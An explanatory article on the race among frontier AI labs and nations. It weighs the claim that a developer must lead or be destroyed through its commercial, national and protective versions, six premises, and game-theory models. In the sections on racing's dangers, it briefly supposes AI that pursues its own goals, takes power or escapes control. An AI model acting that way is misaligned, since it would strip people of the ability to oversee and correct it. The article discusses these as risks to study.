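# Competitive pressure among frontier AI developers and the claim that a developer must lead or be destroyed

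## What is the "lead or be destroyed" claim?

The "lead or be destroyed" claim is that a developer or country that is not first in AI will suffer a loss it cannot recover from. This belief underlies a common statement by companies that build the most capable AI systems, which often say they cannot risk slowing down. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey of the ways AI could cause large-scale harm, described nations and corporations that feel they must build and deploy AI rapidly to "secure their positions and survive."

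Racing means developing as fast as possible, and accepting extra risk to do so, because a rival might arrive first. Companies can compete without racing, for example by releasing a model early because it is ready. A company is racing if it drops a week of safety tests because a rival is about to release.

People who make the claim mean different things by "destroyed". Some mean that the company will lose its customers and funding, others that the country will fall under a rival's power, and others that a careless developer will build advanced AI first and harm everyone. Evidence for one of these outcomes is not evidence for the others, though speakers easily switch between them.

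### The frontier labs and what they compete for

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. In late 2026 the leaders are three American companies, Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Leads in this industry are short, at least for now. None of the three has held the lead in paid models for long, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, are about four months behind on average, according to the research institute Epoch AI. They include those of the Chinese company Moonshot.

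Customers can switch developers quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to Ramp data cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). But on Vercel, a platform that routes software developers' requests to different models, open models handled 13% of the text in April and more than half in August, TechCentral.ie reported. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there.

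The labs also compete for capital, which pays for nearly everything else they need. When Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) described going first as an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centers and talent. Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, and it owes that money even if its business does poorly. They compete for researchers too, because a handful of them can leave and start a rival, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic in 2021.

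### Losing the market

In the commercial version of the claim, a lab whose models fall behind loses customers, then investors, and then the computing power it would need to catch up. Anthropic stated a mild form of this in its IPO prospectus in September 2026. Wang and Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* that the company told investors new models drive its usage and therefore its revenue. The company called a constant rhythm of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development." The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found a stronger statement in the version published the following month. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he reads Anthropic as saying that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors and progress speeds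 up.

Anthropic's sales figures give this some support. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. But customers who stay with a lab tend to move to its newest model anyway, so the share would be high even if nobody had left for a competitor.

The third quarter of 2026 is stronger evidence. Mowshowitz describes it as a rough patch for Anthropic, whose models had slipped in practical quality relative to its rivals'. Quarterly revenue growth fell from 145% to 45%, and the valuation investors expected dropped from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion. Falling behind hurt Anthropic, but the company was not being destroyed, since its revenue still grew by almost half in three months.

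Staying behind for longer could be more dangerous, because a lab's spending commitments are fixed. Anthropic's $417 billion of commitments equal nearly 13 years of sales at the pace of the first half of 2026, or about six at the pace of the third quarter. The company held roughly $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The commercial version of the claim is most plausible for a lab that has borrowed heavily against future growth and then stays behind for a year or two, and much less plausible for one that loses first place for a few months.

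### Losing to China

On September 8, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied the claim to nations. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as saying of China, "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters." He concluded that the United States cannot pause, because China won't. The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*, a Bloomberg report of the same event, adds that Bessent expected even the large US defense budget would not protect the country if China pulled ahead. His remarks appear to have been aimed at Americans who object to data centers near their homes.

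This argument combines two separate claims, that coming second would be ruinous and that the rival will not stop. Bessent could be right that the rival will not stop but wrong about the ruin, in which case a pause would do the United States some harm without ruining it.

The claim that second place would ruin even a country with nuclear weapons and a huge economy usually rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals for good. Somewhat better software would not give a country that advantage, but an AI that could disable every other country's weapons, and keep them disabled, might. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper critical of the national version of the claim, argues that the whole case depends on such an advantage. Any AI powerful enough to confer one is a plausible thing to race for. Without one, losing "loses much of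 its anticipated horror", although the benefits of progress would still be worth having. The paper also points out that a race needs a finish line. Countries compete over economic growth all the time, and nobody thinks that the one with the lower figure has lost for good.

The same paper separates two reasons a country might have for racing. If it races out of self-interest, it needs only to believe that winning is good for itself. If its leaders claim a moral duty to race, they must show that their victory would be much better for the world than the rival's. American statements often combine the two. In an essay that the paper quotes, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI, arguing that China sees the technology as a means of controlling its population. That is a moral argument, and it would give a Chinese official no reason to stop racing.

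The belief that falling behind means destruction also makes greater risks seem acceptable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. To someone who equates second place with total loss, a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe can seem preferable.

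### The careful developer's argument

The protective version of the claim is that powerful AI is coming whatever any one group does, so a careful developer must be at the front to keep a careless one from getting there alone. It is the oldest of the three versions inside the labs, and it contributed to the founding of two of those labs.

OpenAI began this way. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk gave a similar account in April 2026, in the trial over OpenAI's history. He testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI when OpenAI was founded, and that its co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for ranking human survival above that of AI (The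 Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Musk was by then a bitter opponent of OpenAI, so his testimony deserves some caution, but the 2015 email supports his main point, that the founders meant OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Musk left in 2018, and Altman testified that Musk had lost faith in the project. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported an email shown in court in which Musk doubted that OpenAI would ever be a "serious counterweight" to DeepMind, Google's AI lab.

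Three years after Musk left, a group of OpenAI researchers started a rival company, roughly as OpenAI had set out to rival Google. They founded Anthropic in 2021 out of concern about safe development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). All seven co-founders had worked at OpenAI, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*.

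The fullest statement of their reasoning is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company argued that the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It also argued that if large models do turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will require large models. On this view, researchers confined to weaker systems would miss the most serious problems. But the post also says that safety-motivated work must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and warns that rapid progress may set off races in which companies or nations deploy untrustworthy systems.

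This argument supports being near the front. The claim that a developer must be first needs a further reason, such as that the leader sets the standards others follow or that the final stage of development will be too fast for anyone else to matter. Even so, by 2026 the pressure was toward more powerful AI. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* identified the central paradox of Anthropic's prospectus as the idea that the company must make AI more powerful to make it safer.

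The most obvious objection to the protective version also comes from the founding stories. Each group that set out to restrain a dangerous competitor became another competitor, and OpenAI is now Anthropic's chief rival. This shows that people who are sincerely concerned about a race can still add to it. Defenders can reply that without these groups, Google would have dominated the field and less safety research would have been done at the frontier. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the record does not settle the matter.

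### A promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that it had to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any effect on how the technology changed society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient." But it also worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) might become a race with no time for precautions. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

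The clause directly contradicts the lead-or-ruin claim in at least one case, because it treats second place as acceptable if the winner is careful. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a later OpenAI post, cited the clause as one way the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

The charter's commitment was hard to apply from the start because it leaves the details to case-by-case agreements and names no outside judge of whether a rival counts as safety-conscious. The words "before we do" are also hard to apply, because when several labs are almost level, each can believe it will succeed first.

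*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement of how OpenAI would operate, omits the promise. The nearest thing in it is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) took the omission to mean that the company would no longer step aside. That may prove right, but the text is less definite, because OpenAI continued to publish the charter with the promise intact.

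### Slowing down, alone or together

Pacing, the alternative to racing, means developing capabilities more slowly than is possible so that safety work can keep up, though it need not mean a halt. Unilateral restraint is pacing by one lab without assurance that its rivals will do the same. A common rule is a limit on speed that binds every competing developer at once.

Anthropic has tried a little unilateral restraint. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, releasing it only when the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. This delayed the product but not the model's training. By 2026 the company firmly opposed stopping alone, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to halt training while competitors pressed ahead (Fortune, 2026). In September 2026 its chief executive,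 Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for frontier development to be paced, and ten days later Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model. The essay and the release are consistent if most of Amodei's proposals are worth carrying out only across the whole industry, a view that Mowshowitz finds in the prospectus.

### Talk of a race, and the race itself

Some scholars were studying this language years before the present contest took shape. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as a race. The dangers they considered included corner-cutting on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. The description can do damage by itself, because a government that wrongly believes its rival is racing may start to race, and the rival may follow.

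Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh saw some substance in the talk. They noted that industry groups were already competing for a limited pool of talented researchers and that China had announced ambitions for global leadership. But they also looked for other ways to describe the work that would encourage collaboration.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, later tried to measure how common such talk was. It searched more than 4,000 articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for language presenting AI as a competition. The number of articles using such language grew, but their share of all AI coverage peaked in 2015. Most of these articles used the language to explain events. In the United States, the people who most often used it to push for change came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense. The count covers only three English-language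 outlets and ends in 2019. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the industry's biggest companies promoted the race with China after that, in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings.

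## Does the claim justify racing?

A developer can believe that falling behind would ruin it and still have no good reason to race. To justify racing, it needs several further beliefs. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. Being first brings a large and lasting advantage.
2. Rivals will press on whatever you do.
3. A rival's win would be ruinous.
4. Racing makes you much more likely to be first.
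5. The danger that racing adds is smaller than the danger of losing.
6. Nothing short of racing would protect you.

Advocates usually state one or two of these premises and assume the rest. Mateusz, who examined the American version of the argument in early 2025 for the research group Convergence Analysis, found that people debated whether the United States should race but left the underlying assumptions mostly unexamined. A premise that is only partly true may support a milder policy, such as staying close to the front.

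### How long a lead lasts

In late 2025 and early 2026, Google and OpenAI repeatedly traded first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI produces by combining the results of many tests into a single score. Google took the highest score on November 18, 2025, and OpenAI passed it 23 days later. Google regained the lead after ten more weeks, and OpenAI took it back two weeks after that and still held it in mid-May. Each new leader beat the old one by only about a point, and the error range on each score is several points wide, so the two labs may have been level throughout. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a one-point lead equals about 26 days of progress.

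American labs have a longer lead over Chinese ones. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The gap stayed between four and 14 months.

Other measurements from 2026 suggest a closer contest. *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that Stanford University's annual AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, though a percentage on a test does not convert neatly into months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open model Moonshot announced in July, came third on testing company Artificial Analysis's index, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Moonshot's own results were more favorable,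 with K3 beating the OpenAI model on 19 of 35 tests and the Anthropic model on 12. The outside ranking is better evidence because companies choose which tests to publish.

All these figures describe released models. A lab with something much better in-house could have a longer lead than anyone outside can see.

Short leads are normal for a new technology. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander argues that electricity, cars and computers made Edison, Ford and Gates rich but barely changed the balance of power between countries, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or had nothing close to them. Alexander thinks AI is usually more like the stealth bomber. When the United States built one, its enemies had planes that were somewhat easier to detect. Similarly, a country two years behind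 in AI has somewhat worse AI.

### When AI builds the next AI

Recursive self-improvement is the best reason to expect AI to be an exception. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and might be only a year or two from building its next generation by itself. Whoever led at that point could extend the lead with every generation. Amodei calls this a "runaway advantage" and wants to make sure no authoritarian country gets there first.

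A small lead could suddenly matter if AI progress accelerated sharply. Suppose two labs follow the same path, one three months behind the other, and capability can be measured by a number that doubles at regular intervals. If it doubles once a year, the leader's capability is about 19% higher than the follower's. If it doubles every month, the leader's capability is eight times the follower's, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times. But the follower will catch up three months after growth levels off, unless the leader has used the time to stop it. A permanent advantage therefore requires both a sharp acceleration and a leader willing and able to disable its rivals before they catch up.

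*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Alexander was skeptical of such an acceleration because computing power often limits progress, but he wrote before GPT-5, when AI did far less of the labs' own work.

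In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a decisive strategic advantage might require a very long lead, which would be hard to keep. In their example, a country at level 30 of AI capability might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Returns to computing power and data may diminish, which would make catching up easier than pushing ahead. Followers can also train their models on the leader's output, or steal the model itself. They report that AI companies' security is generally thought to be at level two or three on a common five-level scale, where level five can withstand a determined attack by a powerful state.

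A country gains an advantage from AI only if it controls that AI, and control would be hardest in a very fast takeoff. Alexander says that everyone he knows who believes in such a takeoff also expects it to end in disaster, because nobody would have time to fix the AI at one level of capability before it reached the next.

Mateusz adds that being much stronger is often not enough to impose one's will. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed to get the political result it wanted in any of them. These cases show that a decisive advantage would have to be very large, though an AI that could disarm an opponent without a war would provide a different kind of strength.

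Today's short leads show that nobody has a lasting advantage yet, but they do not refute the self-improvement argument, which is about a period that has not fully arrived. The first premise is a forecast, and it is plausible only if progress speeds up greatly while somebody stays in control of it.

### Would rivals press on regardless?

Amodei states the argument for the second premise most clearly. He writes that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast. He argues that if every company in the democracies slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going." He thinks the technology is too valuable for them to give up, and he sees no means of enforcement that could persuade them to stop.

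This is convincing for companies. Leads are short, which makes a lasting advantage doubtful but also means that when one lab stops, several others are only weeks behind it. If Anthropic halted, OpenAI could overtake it without changing its plans.

The argument is harder to assess for countries. China certainly wants to be strong in AI. Mateusz found a lot of talk about leading in AI and using it to expand China's economic, political and military power. Chinese labs are close behind the American ones, and by October 2025 people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, according to an NBC News report cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

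Wanting strong AI is different from racing to AGI in order to dominate everyone else, and there is little public evidence that China is doing the latter. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 study of race rhetoric, found no support for the idea in China's public statements, its known investments or the way it concentrates resources. Mateusz concluded that the Communist Party treats AI as one priority among many and is mostly interested in specific applications. In 2024 a US congressional commission proposed a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that its report cited no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking a decisive advantage through AGI.

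Governments' behavior also suggests that they don't expect AGI to be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed in 2025 that governments were putting relatively little money into the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between countries, and that developers gave away many leading models. A government that thought AGI would decide who rules the world would hardly let Moonshot publish its best model for anyone to download. The United States has not acted consistently on that belief either. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and agreed to allow exports of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

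This evidence has limits. A government with a secret program would try to look uninterested, and some of the scholars who find no race are also campaigning against one. Intentions can change within months, so observations from 2025 are a weak guide to 2027. But people who want to race because China is already racing ought to have evidence that it is, and they have produced little.

The second premise also requires that China would race whatever the United States did, not just that it is racing now. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this unlikely, because an American race would itself convince Chinese leaders that they had to win. They take no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race no matter what, and they call that certainty unrealistic. A president would never be certain, but might reasonably put the chance at 70% or 90%. Their case has a gap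 because they do not say how high that chance would have to be before racing made sense.

Even Amodei, the best-known defender of the premise, does not conclude that democracies should go as fast as they can. He proposes denying China advanced chips and the machines that make them, which would slow it by a few years. Democracies could then use part of that time to build AI more carefully, with laws and industry standards to limit competition among their own companies. He published this proposal eight months before he called for pacing frontier AI development.

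### If a rival won

Amodei's account of defeat starts from what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, meaning millions of AIs, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner and much faster. A government that alone had these AIs could direct swarms of armed drones, read and interpret the world's electronic communications, and tailor propaganda to each citizen. Dictators now depend on people to carry out their orders, and many people refuse to do certain things. An army of machines would remove that limit. Amodei worries most about China, which combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a surveillance system that already uses AI.

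A country facing conquest could threaten to use nuclear weapons, but Amodei argues that powerful AI might undermine this deterrent by locating nuclear submarines, manipulating the people who operate the weapons, or blinding the satellites that detect a launch. It might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda, without any single moment at which a nuclear response made sense. The political scientist James Fearon is less worried, and argues that countermeasures could defeat such attacks even if a superintelligence planned them. Neither view rests on experience, and Amodei himself says that deterrence may still work, but that the stakes are too high to rely on it.

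Another objection is that we should worry about whether a country is aggressive rather than whether it is autocratic. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* points out that a government can oppress its own people without threatening anyone else's, and that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from Chinese AI. This is a fair correction to arguments that treat autocracy and aggression as the same. It is less reassuring if the advantage really is decisive, because a country's past restraint may be partly due to the strength of its neighbors, who would then be too weak to deter it.

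Alexander doubts that it would matter much who won, at least in the most extreme case. He argues that if AI made nearly everything abundant, even a bad ruler would have little reason to oppress anyone. China imprisoned Uyghurs because it feared a revolt, and nobody could revolt against a government that powerful. Alexander admits that the argument holds only if the winner has some minimum of decency. People who dislike the ruler's idea of decency would have no remedy.

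Winning also carries risks. Amodei, who heads an AI company, lists democratic governments and AI companies among those who might abuse powerful AI, and admits that it is awkward for him to include the companies. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator at home. The third premise is sound if a rival would have a decisive strategic advantage. But the case for racing depends on how much worse a rival's victory would be than one's own, and because winning also carries risks, that difference is smaller than the full harm of losing.

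### Would going faster put you first?

When the leading labs are a few weeks apart, a lab that skips four weeks of safety tests while its rivals carry on as usual may well move from second place to first.

Rivals will probably respond. If they skip the tests too, the ranking stays the same and every lab has a less safe model. A country that cannot keep up can try to steal the leader's model. If it believes that defeat would be permanent, it may go further. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that states in an AGI race would consider sabotage and even missile strikes on data centers. The more a rival fears the leader's victory, the harder it will work to prevent it. Speed therefore helps most against the rivals a country has least reason to race, those who do not notice or do not care.

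A country can also get ahead by restricting its rival's access to chips. Amodei says that China is several years behind the United States in producing advanced chips in large numbers, and calls refusing to sell them to China perhaps the most important single measure available. Chip controls can lengthen a lead without any American lab dropping a safety test, but they risk signaling to China that the race has begun. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count slowing competitors as one of the two main things a racing country tries to do. The other is avoiding anything that would slow its own labs, which is the part that makes the technology itself more dangerous.

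### The danger racing adds

An inequality shows how the premises fit together. Racing is worthwhile if

(q₁ − q₂) × L > (c₂ − c₁) × C

Here q₁ is the chance that a rival wins if you hold back, and q₂ is the chance if you race. L is how much worse a rival's win would be than your own. The chance of an AI catastrophe is c₁ if you hold back and c₂ if you race, and C is the harm it would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing cuts the chance of a rival's win from 30% to 20% and raises the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 10%. Racing is then worthwhile only if the rival's win would be more than half as bad as the catastrophe. That condition holds for someone who thinks living under a rival is as bad as human extinction, but not for someone who thinks it is a tenth as bad.

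Much of the danger is a shared hazard, meaning that a catastrophe would harm every competitor, whichever one caused it. Racers can best defend the fifth premise by arguing that this hazard already exists if the rival is going to race anyway, and that one more racer adds only a little to it. This defense assumes that the rival will race regardless, so it is no stronger than the second premise.

Supporters of racing also argue, as Anthropic did in 2023, that safety research needs the most advanced models, so slowing AI would slow safety work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a technical solution would remove only one of at least five possible catastrophes, the one in which AI pursues its own goals and takes power. People might also use obedient AI to seize power, or a frightened country might start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI. Rapid change could break one institution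 after another until society collapsed. Or people could gradually hand over decisions to AI because competitors who did so were doing better. Laws, treaties and institutions would have to deal with most of these catastrophes, and they take more time than a race allows.

Their paper gives particular attention to nuclear war. If AI seemed able to find an enemy's submarines and missiles, both sides would be more willing to fire first, whether or not it could actually find them. Faster weapons and automated advice would also give leaders less time to think in a crisis. A race adds to these dangers by raising tension and leaving less time to negotiate.

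Racing might even harm the technical work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its AI stays below the level the developer knows how to handle. Tests can show the developer that it is about to cross that line, but they don't help if competition keeps it from stopping. They add that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

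Safety work per generation halves only if safety research continues at its old pace. If AI does much of that research, labs may do as much safety work in a month of 2027 as they once did in a year, and a faster race need not reduce the amount done for each generation. That would require labs to give safety a steady share of their AI workers, but competition pushes them to use those workers to get ahead.

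Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in 2024 that racing could make AI safer. The United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead by slowing down at the most dangerous stage to get safety right. This is the best argument for racing as a safety measure, and it depends on how long leads last. A lab that is two weeks ahead has no time to spare. The United States, perhaps seven months ahead of China, has more time, but can use it only if its own labs stop racing each other at the right moment. Rendall and his co-authors doubt that China would wait quietly in the meantime, and they see little sign that the current US administration would use a lead to improve safety.

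Katja Grace, who has led large surveys of AI researchers, makes a more basic objection on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet. People may be racing, she says, without being in a situation that rewards it. She compares this to chess champions playing furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, so that playing chess well is a bad way to win. Similarly, the fact that labs are rushing does not show that rushing is in their interest. She thinks the difference matters because people use the race to excuse imposing great risks on others and giving up on persuading rivals to slow down, and both excuses depend on the incentives being real.

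Her other analogy is a race between cities to drag wooden horses through their own gates. Each city fears that its enemies will get the treasure first, and nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A racer could answer that soldiers from the neighboring city's horse will attack everyone anyway. That is true if the hazard is shared, but it is a reason to keep every horse outside. Pulling in a second horse helps only if whatever is inside is likely to be friendly.

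Alexander finds a contradiction in much of the talk about winning. Some people say that worrying about whether AI will obey us is silly because AI is an ordinary technology, but also that delay is unacceptable because China might win. Coming second is tolerable if AI is ordinary, and if AI is powerful enough to make coming second fatal, then whether it will obey us is the most urgent question. A middle case is also possible, in which AI gives one side a large military advantage for a few years before the other catches up. Alexander allows that this might decide a badly timed war. That would be a strong reason to keep up, but a weaker reason to risk losing everything.

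### Is there an alternative?

The sixth premise fails if even one safer policy would work well enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first consider deterrence. Under a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, each great power would threaten to disable any rival project that came close to superintelligence, so nobody would gain by racing. They would use sabotage or cyberattacks if possible, and bombing as a last resort. But better-defended data centers could leave missiles as the only credible threat, and a country might fire them at a project that did not exist. Better algorithms would also let developers do more with fewer chips, until they no longer needed data centers large enough to target. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might buy time, but cannot tell whether it is worth the risk.

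Opponents of racing prefer cooperation. Countries could agree on tests that every advanced system must pass, or agree not to build AGI for now. To trust the agreement, they would need ways to check that others are complying and penalties severe enough to deter cheating. Training the most advanced AI still takes very large data centers, which are fairly easy to monitor. Countries could also share safety research without a treaty, because none of them wants a rival to lose control of its AI. For a similar reason, the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

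The weakness of this proposal is that it may never happen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that estimating the chance of enough cooperation is outside their paper's scope, and they concede that a race may be hard to avoid without it. They show that both sides would be better off with an agreement, but Amodei doubts that anyone could enforce one, and they only partly answer that doubt. He is less pessimistic about biological weapons, where he thinks even dictatorships might accept limits.

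A country can also take a middle course between racing and trusting a treaty. It can stay close behind the leader, protect its models from theft, restrict chip exports and keep negotiating, all without dropping safety tests. If a decisive advantage takes a very long lead, being a few months behind is safe enough. This mixed policy could fail if self-improvement were so fast that a few months decided the outcome. The sixth premise holds only if such fast self-improvement is likely and racing would be safer even then.

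### What each version needs

The commercial version does not require a decisive strategic advantage, since falling a year or two behind could ruin a heavily indebted lab. Such a lab can also count on its rivals to keep racing. But the ruin would be the lab's own, while the danger it adds by racing falls mostly on other people, so the inequality can favor racing for the company but not for the world. The commercial version therefore explains why a lab races but gives nobody else a reason to approve. It also fails on the sixth premise wherever a common rule is possible, because a lab that slows down along with all its competitors does not fall behind.

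The national version of the claim needs all six premises, and the advantage in the first must be decisive. China must also be determined to race whatever the United States does, and the evidence for that is weak. Requiring such a large advantage makes the fifth premise harder to satisfy, because AI powerful enough to subdue a nuclear-armed country is also the kind most likely to escape control.

The protective version depends most on the second premise, because a careful lab has no reason to hurry unless a careless one is coming. Among the labs themselves, that is quite likely. But even if a careful lab builds advanced AI safely, a careless one that follows three weeks later can still cause the catastrophe. The careful lab therefore needs either enough of a lead to stop the others or enough influence to get them to adopt its methods, and present leads are far too short to stop them. It must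 also remain careful, because each risk it takes to stay ahead makes it less important that it wins rather than another lab.

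## Why is it hard for one lab to slow down alone?

A lab can want the whole industry to slow down and still have good reason not to slow down alone. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Fortune (2026). They said that competitive pressure kept any one lab from slowing down by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle from game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Whether the comparison is right depends on what one believes about AI.

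### The prisoner's dilemma

In the original story, the police question two suspects separately. Whatever one suspect does, the other does better by betraying him, but both do better if they both keep silent than if both betray. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed the game in 1950 at RAND, an American research organization, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) recount in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

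Suppose two equally capable labs must each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race or slow down. The winner gets a payoff of 100, representing how much it values winning. The loser gets nothing, and a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. If there is no catastrophe, a lab that races alone always wins, and labs moving at the same speed each win half the time. The chance of catastrophe is zero if both slow down, 10% if one races and 30% if both race.

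The table shows one lab's average payoff, and the other lab's table is identical. If both pace, each has an even chance of getting 100, so its average is 50. If both race, each wins in half of the 70% of cases without a catastrophe, so its average falls to 35. If only one races, it has a 90% chance of getting 100, so its average is 90, and the other gets nothing.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
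| **Lab paces** | 50 | 0 |
| **Lab races** | 90 | 35 |

The lab should race whatever its rival does. Racing raises its payoff from 50 to 90 if the rival slows down, and from 0 to 35 if the rival races. The rival has the same incentive, so both race and end up with 35 each, with a 30% chance of a catastrophe neither wanted. Both could have had 50 if they had slowed down.

If one lab slows down alone here, its payoff falls from 35 to 0, while its rival's rises from 35 to 90. The chance of catastrophe also drops from 30% to 10%, but that doesn't benefit a lab that thinks losing is as bad as a catastrophe.

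Promises don't help either, because each lab would gain by breaking its promise even if it were sure the other lab would keep its own. The labs need something that changes the payoffs, such as a common rule with a penalty. A penalty of more than 40 would make pacing the better choice whatever the rival did.

### Chicken

Now suppose second place is worth 70, because the loser keeps many of its customers and can use much of what the winner invents. The risks stay the same. Two pacing labs average 85 each. Two racing labs would also average 85 without a catastrophe, but the 30% chance of one lowers that to 59.5. A lone racer still gets 90, and a lone pacer has a 90% chance of getting 70, which is worth 63.

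| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab paces** | 85 | 63 |
| **Lab races** | 90 | 59.5 |

If the other lab slows down, a lab still does better by racing. But if the other lab races, it now does better by slowing down, because it would rather come second in a fairly safe world than fight for first place in a dangerous one. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Each driver wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash.

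In a game of chicken, where the worst outcome for each lab is that both race, a lab that is certain its rival will race has a reason to slow down. This contradicts the common argument that a lab must race because its rivals will race anyway. But each lab also wants to race while the other gives way, so it can gain by convincing its rival that it can't stop. It might do this by taking on debts that it can repay only by staying ahead. If both labs do this, neither can slow down.

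The race can be a game of Chicken only if the second racer adds a good deal of danger. In the example, it adds 20 percentage points. Abraham and colleagues model two countries and assume that one racing country is enough to cause the full shared harm. A second racer then adds no danger, so the best reply to a racer is always to race.

### The assurance game

Suppose the loser still gets nothing, but racing is far more dangerous, with a 60% chance of catastrophe if one lab races and a 90% chance if both do.

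| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab paces** | 50 | 0 |
| **Lab races** | 40 | 5 |

A lab now does better by pacing if its rival paces, since pacing brings 50 and racing brings 40. But a lab that expects its rival to race will race too, because racing then brings 5 and pacing brings 0. This is an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the other does, and defects only if it fears the other will. The game has two Nash equilibria, both labs pacing and both labs racing, in which neither lab can do better by changing only its own choice.

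The labs need only partial trust in each other to reach the better result. If a lab thinks its rival will pace with probability q, it expects 50q from pacing and 40q + 5(1 − q) from racing. Pacing is better whenever q is above one third, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma racing is better for every value of q.

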